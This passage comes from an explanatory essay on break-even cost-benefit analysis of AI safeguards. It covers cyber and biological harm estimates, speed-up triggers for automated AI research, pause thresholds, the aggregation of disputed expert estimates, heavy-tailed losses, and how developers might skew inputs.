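The $1 billion in California's law refers to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the legal figure only as a rough reference point. In their inputs, only two of the ten types of attack have an average loss above $1 billion. AI adds about 0.0026 successful attacks a year across these two types, or one every 380 years, for an expected harm of about $10 million a year. On these figures, the $200 million package would be adopted immediately by someone who counted all cybercrime but rejected by someone who cared only about billion-dollar incidents.

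Anterola and colleagues say their estimates for restricted access are guesses. They assume that if a developer admits only vetted customers, the least skilled attackers keep 0.1 per cent of their access and state-backed attackers keep 9 per cent, which leaves $0.32 billion of added harm a year. If attackers keep slightly more than three times as much access as assumed, the harm passes $1 billion a year.

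The 60 per cent success rate against large firms is also doubtful, because it is Mythos Preview's completion rate on the simulated network. Anterola and colleagues get 8.4 per cent when they multiply separate estimates for each stage of such an attack, and they do not resolve the sevenfold difference. The lower rate reduces the estimated harm from attacks on large firms from $18 billion to $2.5 billion.

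The estimate also counts only extra attempts and assumes that existing attackers succeed no more often than before, which makes the total too low. If existing attackers matched the success rates in the first six rows of the table, they would add $96.5 billion a year, more than the whole published total.

### What the cyber trigger implies

Anterola and colleagues say their trigger does not depend on the dollar figures. They justify it by the shift from models that never completed the range to models that sometimes do. That shift is a reason to look closely at a model, but it does not show that safeguards are worth their cost at that point and not earlier.

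The harm estimate can be used to check this, by comparing models on either side of the trigger.

| Result on the range | Added harm per year with public access | If defenders cancel all added harm from common attackers |
|---|---|---|
| No completions | $49.9 billion | $0.25 billion |
| 2 of 10, as for GPT-5.5 | $55.9 billion | $6.25 billion |
| 6 of 10, as for Mythos Preview | $67.9 billion | $18.25 billion |

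In the middle column, a model that never completes the range still adds almost $50 billion in harm a year, because phishing and email fraud don't require a 32-step attack. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a regulator would therefore have to act well before a model first completes the range.

The break-even comparison gives a similar result. With the estimate of yearly harm in place of p × L, a safeguard is worthwhile if r times that harm exceeds C. Anterola and colleagues' guesses imply that ordinary safety filters on a public model prevent about 41 per cent of the harm. The prevented harm is $20.4 billion a year for a model just below the trigger and $23.1 billion for one like GPT-5.5, so waiting for the first completion makes sense only if the filters cost between those two amounts.

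If the filters cost $200 million a year, they break even at about $490 million of added harm. The published estimate would have to be a hundred times too high for waiting for a completion to make sense. Even if nine in ten blocked attackers succeeded with a rival's model, the estimate would still have to be ten times too high.

As the right-hand column shows, the trigger and the $1 billion figure would agree only if defenders offset at least 98.5 per cent of the added harm from common attackers. In that case, a model with no completions would stay below $1 billion and GPT-5.5 would be well above it. Defenders may offset much of the harm, but nobody has shown that they offset nearly all of it.

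The trigger is better suited to a more expensive step, such as admitting only vetted customers. If the developer already has filters, the same guesses imply that this step would prevent another $29.3 billion a year in harm for a model just below the trigger and $32.5 billion for a model like GPT-5.5. Closing a leading model to most of its users might cost society about that much, including the value those users lose. Vetting only the customers who want help with hacking would cost far less, so the developer should do it sooner. Based on these figures, a sensible policy would apply filters to all models of this kind and keep the completion trigger for broad restrictions on access.

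The same check works on triggers that come without a harm estimate. Jackson and colleagues found that one condition in the AI company Magic's policy is that a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find unknown security holes or break critical infrastructure. In Anterola and colleagues' baseline, attackers disrupt critical infrastructure about six times a year, causing $3 billion in harm each time. If attackers spent the same amount and the same share of their attempts succeeded, a tenfold fall in cost would bring 54 more attacks a year and $162 billion in extra harm. Halving the cost would bring six more attacks a year and $18 billion in extra harm.

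Magic's factor of ten therefore makes sense for affordable safeguards only if cost isn't the main limit on these attackers. That may be true, since fear of retaliation probably deters states more than cost does, but Magic would need to support it with evidence about the attackers.

### Biological safeguards

Forecasts can provide the missing probability for biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert's forecast of the yearly risk of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.85 percentage points lower with safeguards than without them, assuming AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus.

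For an epidemic that kills exactly 100,000 people, that drop prevents 850 expected deaths a year. At $14.2 million per death prevented, the benefit is $12.1 billion, about 60 times the package's $200 million cost. Judging by the few reported costs, real safeguards such as OpenAI's monitoring seem to cost about as much as the package.

But no single developer could achieve the whole drop, because it also depends on other developers protecting their models and on governments making sellers of synthetic genetic material screen orders. The Forecasting Research Institute gives one figure for all the measures together, which doesn't show how much each contributes.

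The useful question is how much of the drop a developer must be responsible for before its package is worthwhile.

| Share of the drop due to the developer | Expected deaths prevented per year | Value per year | Worth $200 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 850 | $12.1 billion | Yes |
| 5% | 43 | $600 million | Yes |
| 2.5% | 21 | $300 million | Yes |
| 1.7% | 14 | $200 million | Break-even |
| 1% | 8.5 | $120 million | No |

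If model safeguards accounted for half of the drop and the developer for a twentieth of that half, the developer's share would be 2.5 per cent and the package would just pass.

All of these figures apply only if AI already lets half of non-experts make the virus. Novices in Active Site's trial fell far short of that, even on easier laboratory tasks. The follow-up survey by Parry and colleagues is more useful for setting a trigger, because forecasters estimated the risk for several levels of success in a future trial. Their median estimate of the yearly risk was 0.3 per cent if 5 per cent of novices succeeded, 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent did, and 1.3 per cent if 50 per cent did.

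If risk rises linearly between the first two results, each extra percentage point of novice success adds about 0.02 percentage points to the yearly risk, or 20 expected deaths, valued at $284 million. Preventing 70 per cent of those deaths would be worth $199 million a year, almost exactly what the package costs. If the package protected every model, the trigger for the whole AI industry would therefore be a rise of one percentage point in novice success. For a developer responsible for a twentieth of the risk, the trigger would be a rise of 20 points, from 5 to 25 per cent.

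The size of the trial limits how low such a trigger can be. A trial with the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 25 per cent needs about 50 people in each group, fewer than Active Site had. Detecting a rise from 5 to 6 per cent with the same chance would require about 8,000 in each group. A regulator who wanted the lower trigger could not rely on laboratory trials to show when a model had crossed it.

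The results also depend on which forecasters the developer believes. The 15 people who had predicted Active Site's results most accurately gave a median estimate of 0.10 per cent for the yearly risk from all human causes after they learned the results. Even if AI caused all of that risk and safeguards removed all of it, a developer responsible for a twentieth of it would prevent only five expected deaths a year, worth $71 million, which is less than the package costs.

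That conclusion depends on the assumption that every epidemic kills exactly 100,000 people, the minimum in the survey. In one version of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, adding 12,000 expected deaths, which implies an average of 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. At that average, the $71 million becomes about $1 billion and the package easily passes. Another version implies an average of two million, so the choice of version matters much less than the choice between an average and the minimum.

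On these figures, Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have been reasonable in adding biological safeguards as a precaution. If the safeguards cost $200 million a year and stopped 70 per cent of attacks, and an average epidemic killed 1.4 million people, the companies only needed to believe that a model added about 1 in 70,000 to the yearly risk to justify them. If an average epidemic killed 100,000, the figure is 1 in 5,000. Someone who thinks the companies acted too early would have to argue that the added risk was even lower, or that the safeguards cost far more.

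### Where the speed-up triggers come from

Triggers for automated AI research are harder to check because they describe a rate of progress, not a harm. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate, and OpenAI's is five times the 2024 rate for several months. Google DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

Anterola and colleagues looked for a number that would fit all three. They compared how much extra progress each rule allows, which is

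(speed-up − 1) × time

A year at twice the normal rate brings one extra year of progress, as do three months at five times the normal rate (4 × 3 months). They therefore treat the two rules as equivalent if "several months" means three, and propose five times the normal rate for at least three months as a minimum for every company.

The equivalence is sensitive to its assumptions. If "several months" means six, OpenAI's rule allows two extra years of progress. Anterola and colleagues also assume the same baseline for both companies, although OpenAI uses 2024 and Anthropic's earlier policies used 2018 to 2024. If progress was faster in 2024 than in the years before, OpenAI's fivefold speed-up is larger than it seems. More importantly, their method finds a number that companies have already accepted, which may help a regulator get agreement but doesn't show that the number is safe.

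They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and apply the rule to Mythos Preview using Anthropic's own version of the index. Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025, which is a rate of 43.6 points a year. That is about 2.7 times the baseline of 16.4 points a year, measured from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To reach a factor of five, Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175.

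The factor of 2.7 is rough because the baseline rests on only two models and Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a chart. It is above Anthropic's factor of two, but it covers only four and a half months. By their formula, Anthropic gained about 0.6 extra years of progress in that time.

Their proposed rule would miss a company that ran at four times the trend for a year and gained three extra years of progress, but it would catch one that ran at five times the trend for three months and gained only one. A limit on the extra progress itself, such as one year, would catch both. Companies could also delay a release to make their progress look slower, so Anterola and colleagues suggest that outside auditors may need to see models before release.

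They would count a speed-up whether or not AI caused it, because faster progress makes other risks worse in either case. That makes the rule easier to apply than Anthropic's, which also requires that automated research plausibly caused much of the speed-up.

### What a pause would imply

Anterola and colleagues think modeling the harm from automated AI research is infeasible because nothing like it has happened before. Working backwards can still show what someone would have to believe to require a pause.

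Suppose a fivefold speed-up requires a three-month pause, which costs society $3.5 billion and removes a tenth of the added probability of a disaster. The pause then breaks even when the expected harm is $35 billion. If it removes only a hundredth, the expected harm has to be $350 billion.

| Loss if the disaster happens | Break-even probability if the pause removes a tenth | If it removes a hundredth |
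|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 35% | Never worthwhile |
| $18 trillion, the US toll from Covid-19 | 0.19% | 1.9% |
| $4.8 quadrillion, the death of everyone in the United States | 0.0007%, or 1 in 140,000 | 0.007%, or 1 in 14,000 |

These probabilities cover the whole period in which the pause could make a difference.

Someone who thinks automated research could kill everyone in the country needs very little confidence in that danger to support the pause, while someone who expects a $100 billion accident at worst needs a great deal. The table makes their disagreement clear, but it can't justify setting the pause at five times the trend. The calculation doesn't use that factor, so a pause at twice or ten times the trend would give the same figures.

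To justify the factor, a developer would need to show how the added probability rises with the speed of progress, and that it passes break-even at a factor of about five. Nobody has evidence for this relationship. A developer that cited the table to support its trigger would be reasoning in a circle, because it would have chosen the trigger first and then used the table to find beliefs that justify it.

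### Tying a speed-up trigger to response time

A developer can derive a speed-up trigger without estimating the loss if it knows how long its safeguards take to build. Suppose a safeguard takes six months, and the developer starts work when its models are one year of normal progress away from a dangerous capability. At twice the normal rate, the models become dangerous just as the safeguard is ready. At any faster rate they get there first. In general,

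highest safe speed-up = warning time at the normal rate / time to build the safeguard

Anthropic's factor of two would follow from these figures. To tolerate a factor of five, the developer would need a head start of two and a half years of normal progress.

Response time also shows why the two companies' rules are not equivalent. Suppose each developer waits until its trigger is met, then spends six months building a safeguard while progress continues at the higher rate. Under the twofold rule, the speed-up lasts 18 months in total and brings 18 months of extra progress, while under the fivefold rule it lasts nine months and brings 36 months of extra progress. Anthropic can act even sooner, because its threshold also counts progress it expects but has not yet seen.

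OpenAI's promise to halt development solves this problem if the halt lasts until the safeguards are working, because the extra progress then stops at 12 months. A shared trigger of five times the trend would need a similar halt, while a trigger of twice the trend could come with less strict measures. This is a better reason to match the stricter response to the higher threshold than any currently available estimate of the loss, and a developer can test it against its own records of how long safeguards took to build.

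## Deciding when the inputs are disputed

People who disagree about p can still agree about a mitigation if all their estimates fall on the same side of p*. Suppose experts' estimates of the added probability of the $100 billion attack range from 0.1 to 5 per cent a year, and the developer can choose among three mitigations that would each prevent 70 per cent of attacks.

| Cost per year | Break-even probability | Expert who says 0.1% | Expert who says 5% |
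|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 0.029% | Adopt | Adopt |
| $200 million | 0.29% | Do not adopt | Adopt |
| $20 billion | 29% | Do not adopt | Do not adopt |

The experts' estimates differ by a factor of fifty, but the disagreement only affects the decision on the $200 million package. They would all adopt any mitigation that cost less than $70 million a year and all reject any that cost more than $3.5 billion.

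### Which inputs change the answer

The same check works for the size of the loss and the package's effect. If the package costs $200 million and stops 70 per cent of attacks, all the experts would adopt it for an attack causing more than $286 billion in losses, or about 20,000 deaths, and none would for an attack causing less than $5.7 billion, or about 400 deaths.

The experts would still disagree about a more effective package, because even one that stopped every attack would break even above the lowest expert estimate. They would all agree to reject a package that stopped less than 4 per cent of attacks.

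It also helps to vary the inputs together:

| Loss per attack | Package stops 35% | Package stops 70% | Package stops 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 5.7%, all reject | 2.9%, disputed | 2.2%, disputed |
| $100 billion | 0.57%, disputed | 0.29%, disputed | 0.22%, disputed |
| $1 trillion | 0.057%, all adopt | 0.029%, all adopt | 0.022%, all adopt |

The experts have no reason to argue about whether the classifiers stop 35 or 90 per cent of attackers if the decision is about a trillion-dollar attack, because either figure leads to the same decision. The choice of figure could change the decision for a $10 billion attack.

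### RAND's break-even studies

RAND has applied this reasoning to AI policy twice. In October 2025 it published a study of the conditions under which the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks would justify the costs. Brian Jackson and David Frelinger modelled the study's scenarios on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. Jackson later wrote that even the largest losses, at billions of dollars or more, fall well below a national catastrophe.

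Losses of that size change the kind of evidence a developer needs. If each incident costs $10 million, the $200 million package breaks even at 29 incidents a year. If each costs $1 billion, it breaks even at one incident every three and a half years. Incidents this frequent leave records, so a few years of data could settle a dispute about them, which is not the case for a $100 billion attack.

The other study, from March 2026, covers a major national programme of research into making AI trustworthy. It uses break-even analysis to examine whether the investment could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026).

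Suppose such a programme cost $10 billion in total. To break even, it would have to lower the probability of a $100 billion attack by 10 percentage points over the period in which the research is useful. If it instead prevented a pandemic that cost as much as the American deaths from Covid-19, about $18 trillion, the reduction would have to be only 0.06 points. If the programme had a one in five chance of producing anything useful, a success would have to lower the probability of the attack by 50 points, which is barely conceivable, or that of the pandemic by 0.28 points, which is at least worth arguing about.

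### Losses with a heavy tail

L is an average over attacks of very different sizes, so it depends on how quickly attacks become rarer as they get larger. The table assumes that every attack kills at least 1,000 people and at most eight billion, the world's population.

| When the death toll is ten times higher, attacks are rarer by a factor of | Average deaths per attack | Break-even probability of the $200 million package |
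|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | 1.0% |
| 32 | 3,000 | 0.67% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 0.12% |
| 3.2 | 5.7 million | 0.00036%, or 1 in 280,000 |

Statisticians call the distributions in the lower rows heavy-tailed. Without the cap of eight billion, the averages in the last two rows would be infinite and p* would be zero, so a mitigation with even a tiny effect would be worth any price.

The economist Martin Weitzman derived a result of this kind for climate change in 2009 and called it the dismal theorem. He reasoned that nobody has enough data to rule out extreme warming, so its probability falls only slowly as the warming gets worse, while the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, expected harm is infinite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives no answer.

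William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is heavy enough and people regard the loss of all consumption as infinitely bad. Anyone who regarded it that way would give up almost everything to avoid the slightest chance of it, which nobody does. Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the assumptions, but capping the harm doesn't solve Weitzman's problem, because the result can then depend on the cap. If the cap in the table were the American population of 340 million, the average in the last row would fall from 5.7 million deaths to 1.2 million, while the average in the row above would fall only from 17,000 to about 14,000.

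A developer should therefore calculate p* under more than one assumption about the tail. If the package passes even in the top row, the decision doesn't depend on the tail. If it passes only in the bottom row, the case for the package depends on attacks far larger than any on record, and the developer should say so.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Very large losses cause trouble even when they are finite. If the harm is the death of everyone in the United States, the $200 million package breaks even at a yearly probability of 1 in 17 million. For the death of everyone in the world, the probability is 1 in 400 million. Also counting a hundred thousand times as many future people lowers it to 1 in 40 trillion.

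Nobody can distinguish a probability of 1 in 40 trillion from zero, or rule out that the package would raise the risk by that much, perhaps by sending customers to a more careless rival. At this scale the calculation can't show whether the package helps. Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and threatens a harm so large that a strict follower of expected value has to pay, even though the threat is very unlikely to be real.

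When a probability is very small, it seems better to ask what it is based on than to ignore it because it falls below a cutoff. An estimate of 1 in 20,000 built from attack attempts and success rates should be included in the calculation, but a number that someone made up to stand for "not impossible" should not. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested a cutoff of 1 in 10,000. Under that rule, a developer with a total risk of 1 in 5,000 could split it into ten attack routes of 1 in 50,000 each and ignore them all. The cutoff would also be too high for pandemics. A 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of 1.3 million deaths amounts to 65 expected deaths a year, and preventing 70 per cent of them would be worth about $650 million.

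Most published estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too high for this problem to arise. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) collected groups of past cases that might provide a starting estimate of the risk from superhuman AI, such as the impacts of human intelligence and of corporations. His estimates of the probability that such AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined these groups.

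Even the lowest figure is about 1 in 470,000 a year if the risk is spread evenly. At that level, the expected harm from American deaths alone is $10 billion a year, so a $200 million mitigation would have to remove only 2 per cent of the risk to justify its cost. The dispute about p then matters less than whether anyone knows of a mitigation that would remove that much.

### When the estimate itself may be wrong

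A very low estimate of p is only as good as the argument behind it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper prompted partly by fears that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. The total risk is

(chance the argument is sound × its estimate) + (chance it is flawed × the risk if it is flawed)

Suppose scientists calculate a risk of one in a million. If there is a 1 per cent chance that their argument contains a serious mistake, and the risk would be 1 per cent in that case, the total risk is about 1 in 10,000. Almost all of it comes from the possible mistake, so lowering the calculated risk to one in a billion would barely change the total.

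A second argument would help much more. If it also had a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, independently of the first, both would be flawed one time in 10,000, and the total risk would be about 1 in 500,000. But independence is hard to achieve. Two teams that rely on the same benchmark, or on the same belief that the need for laboratory skill will stop most attackers, could easily be wrong for the same reason.

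In the running example, suppose a developer estimates p at 0.01 per cent, far below the 0.29 per cent trigger. If its estimate is flawed, p might be 2 per cent. The package then becomes worthwhile once the chance of a flaw exceeds about 14 per cent, which is a low bar for a method that can be checked against so few past cases. The 2 per cent is a guess, but leaving out the chance of a flaw means assuming that the method can't fail.

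The correction matters much less for a high estimate, because a low estimate can be wrong by much more in the direction that would change the decision. If the developer had estimated 1 per cent, with a 14 per cent chance that the true figure was 0.01 per cent, the total would be 0.86 per cent, still three times the trigger.

### Ways to decide

Suppose five equally credible experts put p at 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 5 per cent a year. The developer has to turn these estimates into one decision about the $200 million package, and the method it picks can determine that decision.

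| Method | Probability it gives | Adopt the package? | Highest yearly cost it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.2% | No | $140 million |
| Geometric mean | 0.35% | Yes | $240 million |
| Ordinary mean | 1.2% | Yes | $830 million |
| Smallest maximum regret | 2.6% | Yes | $1.8 billion |
| Highest credible probability | 5% | Yes | $3.5 billion |
| Agreement of all experts | 0.1% to 5% | No answer | $70 million |

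The ordinary mean fits the break-even rule best because the rule compares expected harm with cost, but the decision then depends on one expert's estimate of 5 per cent. Without that estimate, the mean falls to 0.23 per cent and the developer would reject the package, so the developer should examine that expert's reasons with particular care.

A crank or a planted expert has little effect on the median. But the median would stay at 0.2 per cent whether the highest estimate was 0.6 or 60 per cent, which is a serious fault when most of the expected harm comes from the possibility that the pessimist is right. The geometric mean (multiply the five estimates and take the fifth root) falls in between. Forecasters often use a version of it, but there is no long record of catastrophes for testing which average does best.

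**Worst-case rules.** The simplest worst-case rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Taken literally, it rejects the package, because an attack could still get through and the developer would lose $100.2 billion instead of $100 billion. The rule makes more sense when applied to probabilities, with the developer using the highest estimate of p. If that estimate is 5 per cent, the expected yearly cost is $5 billion without the package and $1.7 billion with it, so the developer adopts it. However, this lets whoever gives the highest estimate control the decision, and adding experts to the panel can only make the rule stricter.

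Regret is the amount by which a choice turns out worse than the best available one. If p is 0.1 per cent, adopting the package wastes $130 million. If p is 5 per cent, rejecting it loses $3.3 billion. A developer that wants to minimise its largest possible regret will therefore adopt the package. With only two options, this rule means comparing p* with the midpoint between the lowest and highest estimates, so the three experts' estimates in the middle don't affect the decision.

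**Ranges of probability.** Some decision theorists would leave the range as it is, because an average suggests more knowledge than the experts have. The developer then decides only when the whole range lies on one side of p*. For any cost between $70 million and $3.5 billion it doesn't, so the developer needs a default in the meantime. Waiting in effect follows the most optimistic expert, while adopting the package follows the most pessimistic one. A framework that uses ranges should therefore state its default.

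### Options that hold up across scenarios

Another approach is to choose an option that does tolerably well whichever expert is right, rather than look for the best estimate of p. Suppose the developer could also adopt a basic filter that costs $20 million a year and stops 40 per cent of attacks. The table gives the cost of each option plus the expected harm that remains.

| Added probability per year | No mitigation | Basic filter | $200 million package |
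|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $100 million | $80 million | $230 million |
| 0.5% | $500 million | $320 million | $350 million |
| 5% | $5 billion | $3 billion | $1.7 billion |

The package is the best option only in the bottom row, but it never costs more than $150 million above the best option. The filter is best in the other two rows but $1.3 billion worse than the package in the bottom row. A developer that could tolerate a shortfall of $150 million in any scenario would choose the package. One that could tolerate only $100 million would find no option acceptable and would have to look for a new one, such as running the filter now and keeping the rest of the package ready to switch on.

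Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, apply a similar test to government policy. They are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI development outweigh the drawbacks, so they look for measures that have small downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. Their recommendations include making that research more visible to government and developing ways to verify agreements between countries that don't trust each other.

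This is a sensible way to start, and it could win support from people who agree on little else. But it guards only against the regret of doing too much. In the table, the basic filter is the low-regret choice if p turns out to be small, but a developer that stopped there would do badly if p were 5 per cent. Fist and colleagues partly deal with this by treating their measures as preparation for a slowdown, to be followed by thresholds that define when automated research becomes too dangerous.

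Sometimes a decision doesn't depend on the disputed number. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled an AI company that wants more computing power for safety research and can take it from customers or from research into more capable models. In this model, the company should take computing power from customers regardless of how much they would gain from it finishing its most advanced models. It should also take some from capability research only if that gain is below a threshold.

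That threshold stays the same whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 or 75 per cent. Shifting computing from customers to safety early on lowers the chance from 75 to 51 per cent in the pessimistic case and from 25 to 14 per cent in the optimistic one. People whose estimates of the danger differ threefold could therefore agree on where the computing should come from, if they accept the rest of the model, though they might still disagree about how much to take.

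Jones offers similar but looser evidence. Spending at least 1 per cent of national output a year is justified in most of the scenarios and parameter combinations he considers, though the proportion of cases, like his average, depends on the ranges he chose.

### How to choose numbers that give the answer you want

The disagreements discussed so far have been honest. But a developer that doesn't want to pay for the mitigation package can also choose inputs, deliberately or half-deliberately, that make the package seem unjustified, without using any number that looks absurd.

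| Input | Neutral estimate | Estimate of a developer that wants to avoid the package |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $200 million | $400 million |
| Loss per attack | $100 billion | $50 billion |
| Effect | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Break-even probability | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Added probability | 1% | 0.5% |
| Decision | Adopt | Do not adopt |

Each input has changed by a factor of two, which is well within the range of honest disagreement, and together the changes shift the comparison by a factor of 16. The added probability falls from three and a half times the trigger to less than a quarter of it. Estimates of p alone can often differ by far more than a factor of two. Freitas Groff's choice of comparison cases, for example, changed his estimate by a factor of more than 1,000.

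Companies have strong reasons to lean this way. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety. Khlaaf and Myers West reject the arms race as an excuse for weaker standards, partly because American engineers developed the risk thresholds still used in defence and other safety-critical systems during a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. This history counts against the claim that a country in a race has to give up limits on risk, though it doesn't show that safeguards are a small burden.

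People can also skew the inputs in the opposite direction. A campaigner who wants a pause can double the estimated loss and halve the estimated cost, and a company that wants rules to bind its rivals may also prefer alarming numbers.

A developer can publish its figures for C, L and r, and its method for estimating p, before it tests the model. If it later changes one, it should publish the old figure, the new one and the reason. It should also commit in advance to a way of combining expert estimates, because a company that has already seen the five estimates above can avoid the package by choosing the median. Some inputs can be checked later. After a year, the developer knows what the package cost and how many harmless requests it blocked. If a company's cost forecasts are always three times too high, they should no longer be taken on trust.

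**Outside estimates.** *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the American government require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. Insurers are used to estimating rare losses, and they don't sell the AI model. But an insurer risks less money pricing a hypothetical event than selling a real policy, so it has less incentive to be accurate. Insurers also add a margin for uncertainty and profit, which a developer would have to subtract before using the price as an estimate of p × L.

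Outsiders can have interests too. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* reports that Jones is now on leave from Stanford and working at Anthropic, and that he wrote his papers on the subject before the move. His job is relevant when Anthropic's supporters cite his results, but it isn't a reason to reject those results, since anyone can rerun his model with other inputs.

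A developer should publish a range for each input, together with the value at which the decision would change, because a single figure hides how close the decision was. For the neutral estimates in the table, the package stops being worthwhile if the cost rises above $700 million, the loss falls below $29 billion, the effect falls below 0.2 or the added probability falls below 0.29 per cent. Critics can then focus on the input that looks weakest. It is also harder to skew each of the four inputs by a factor of two when readers can see the effect of changing all four together.
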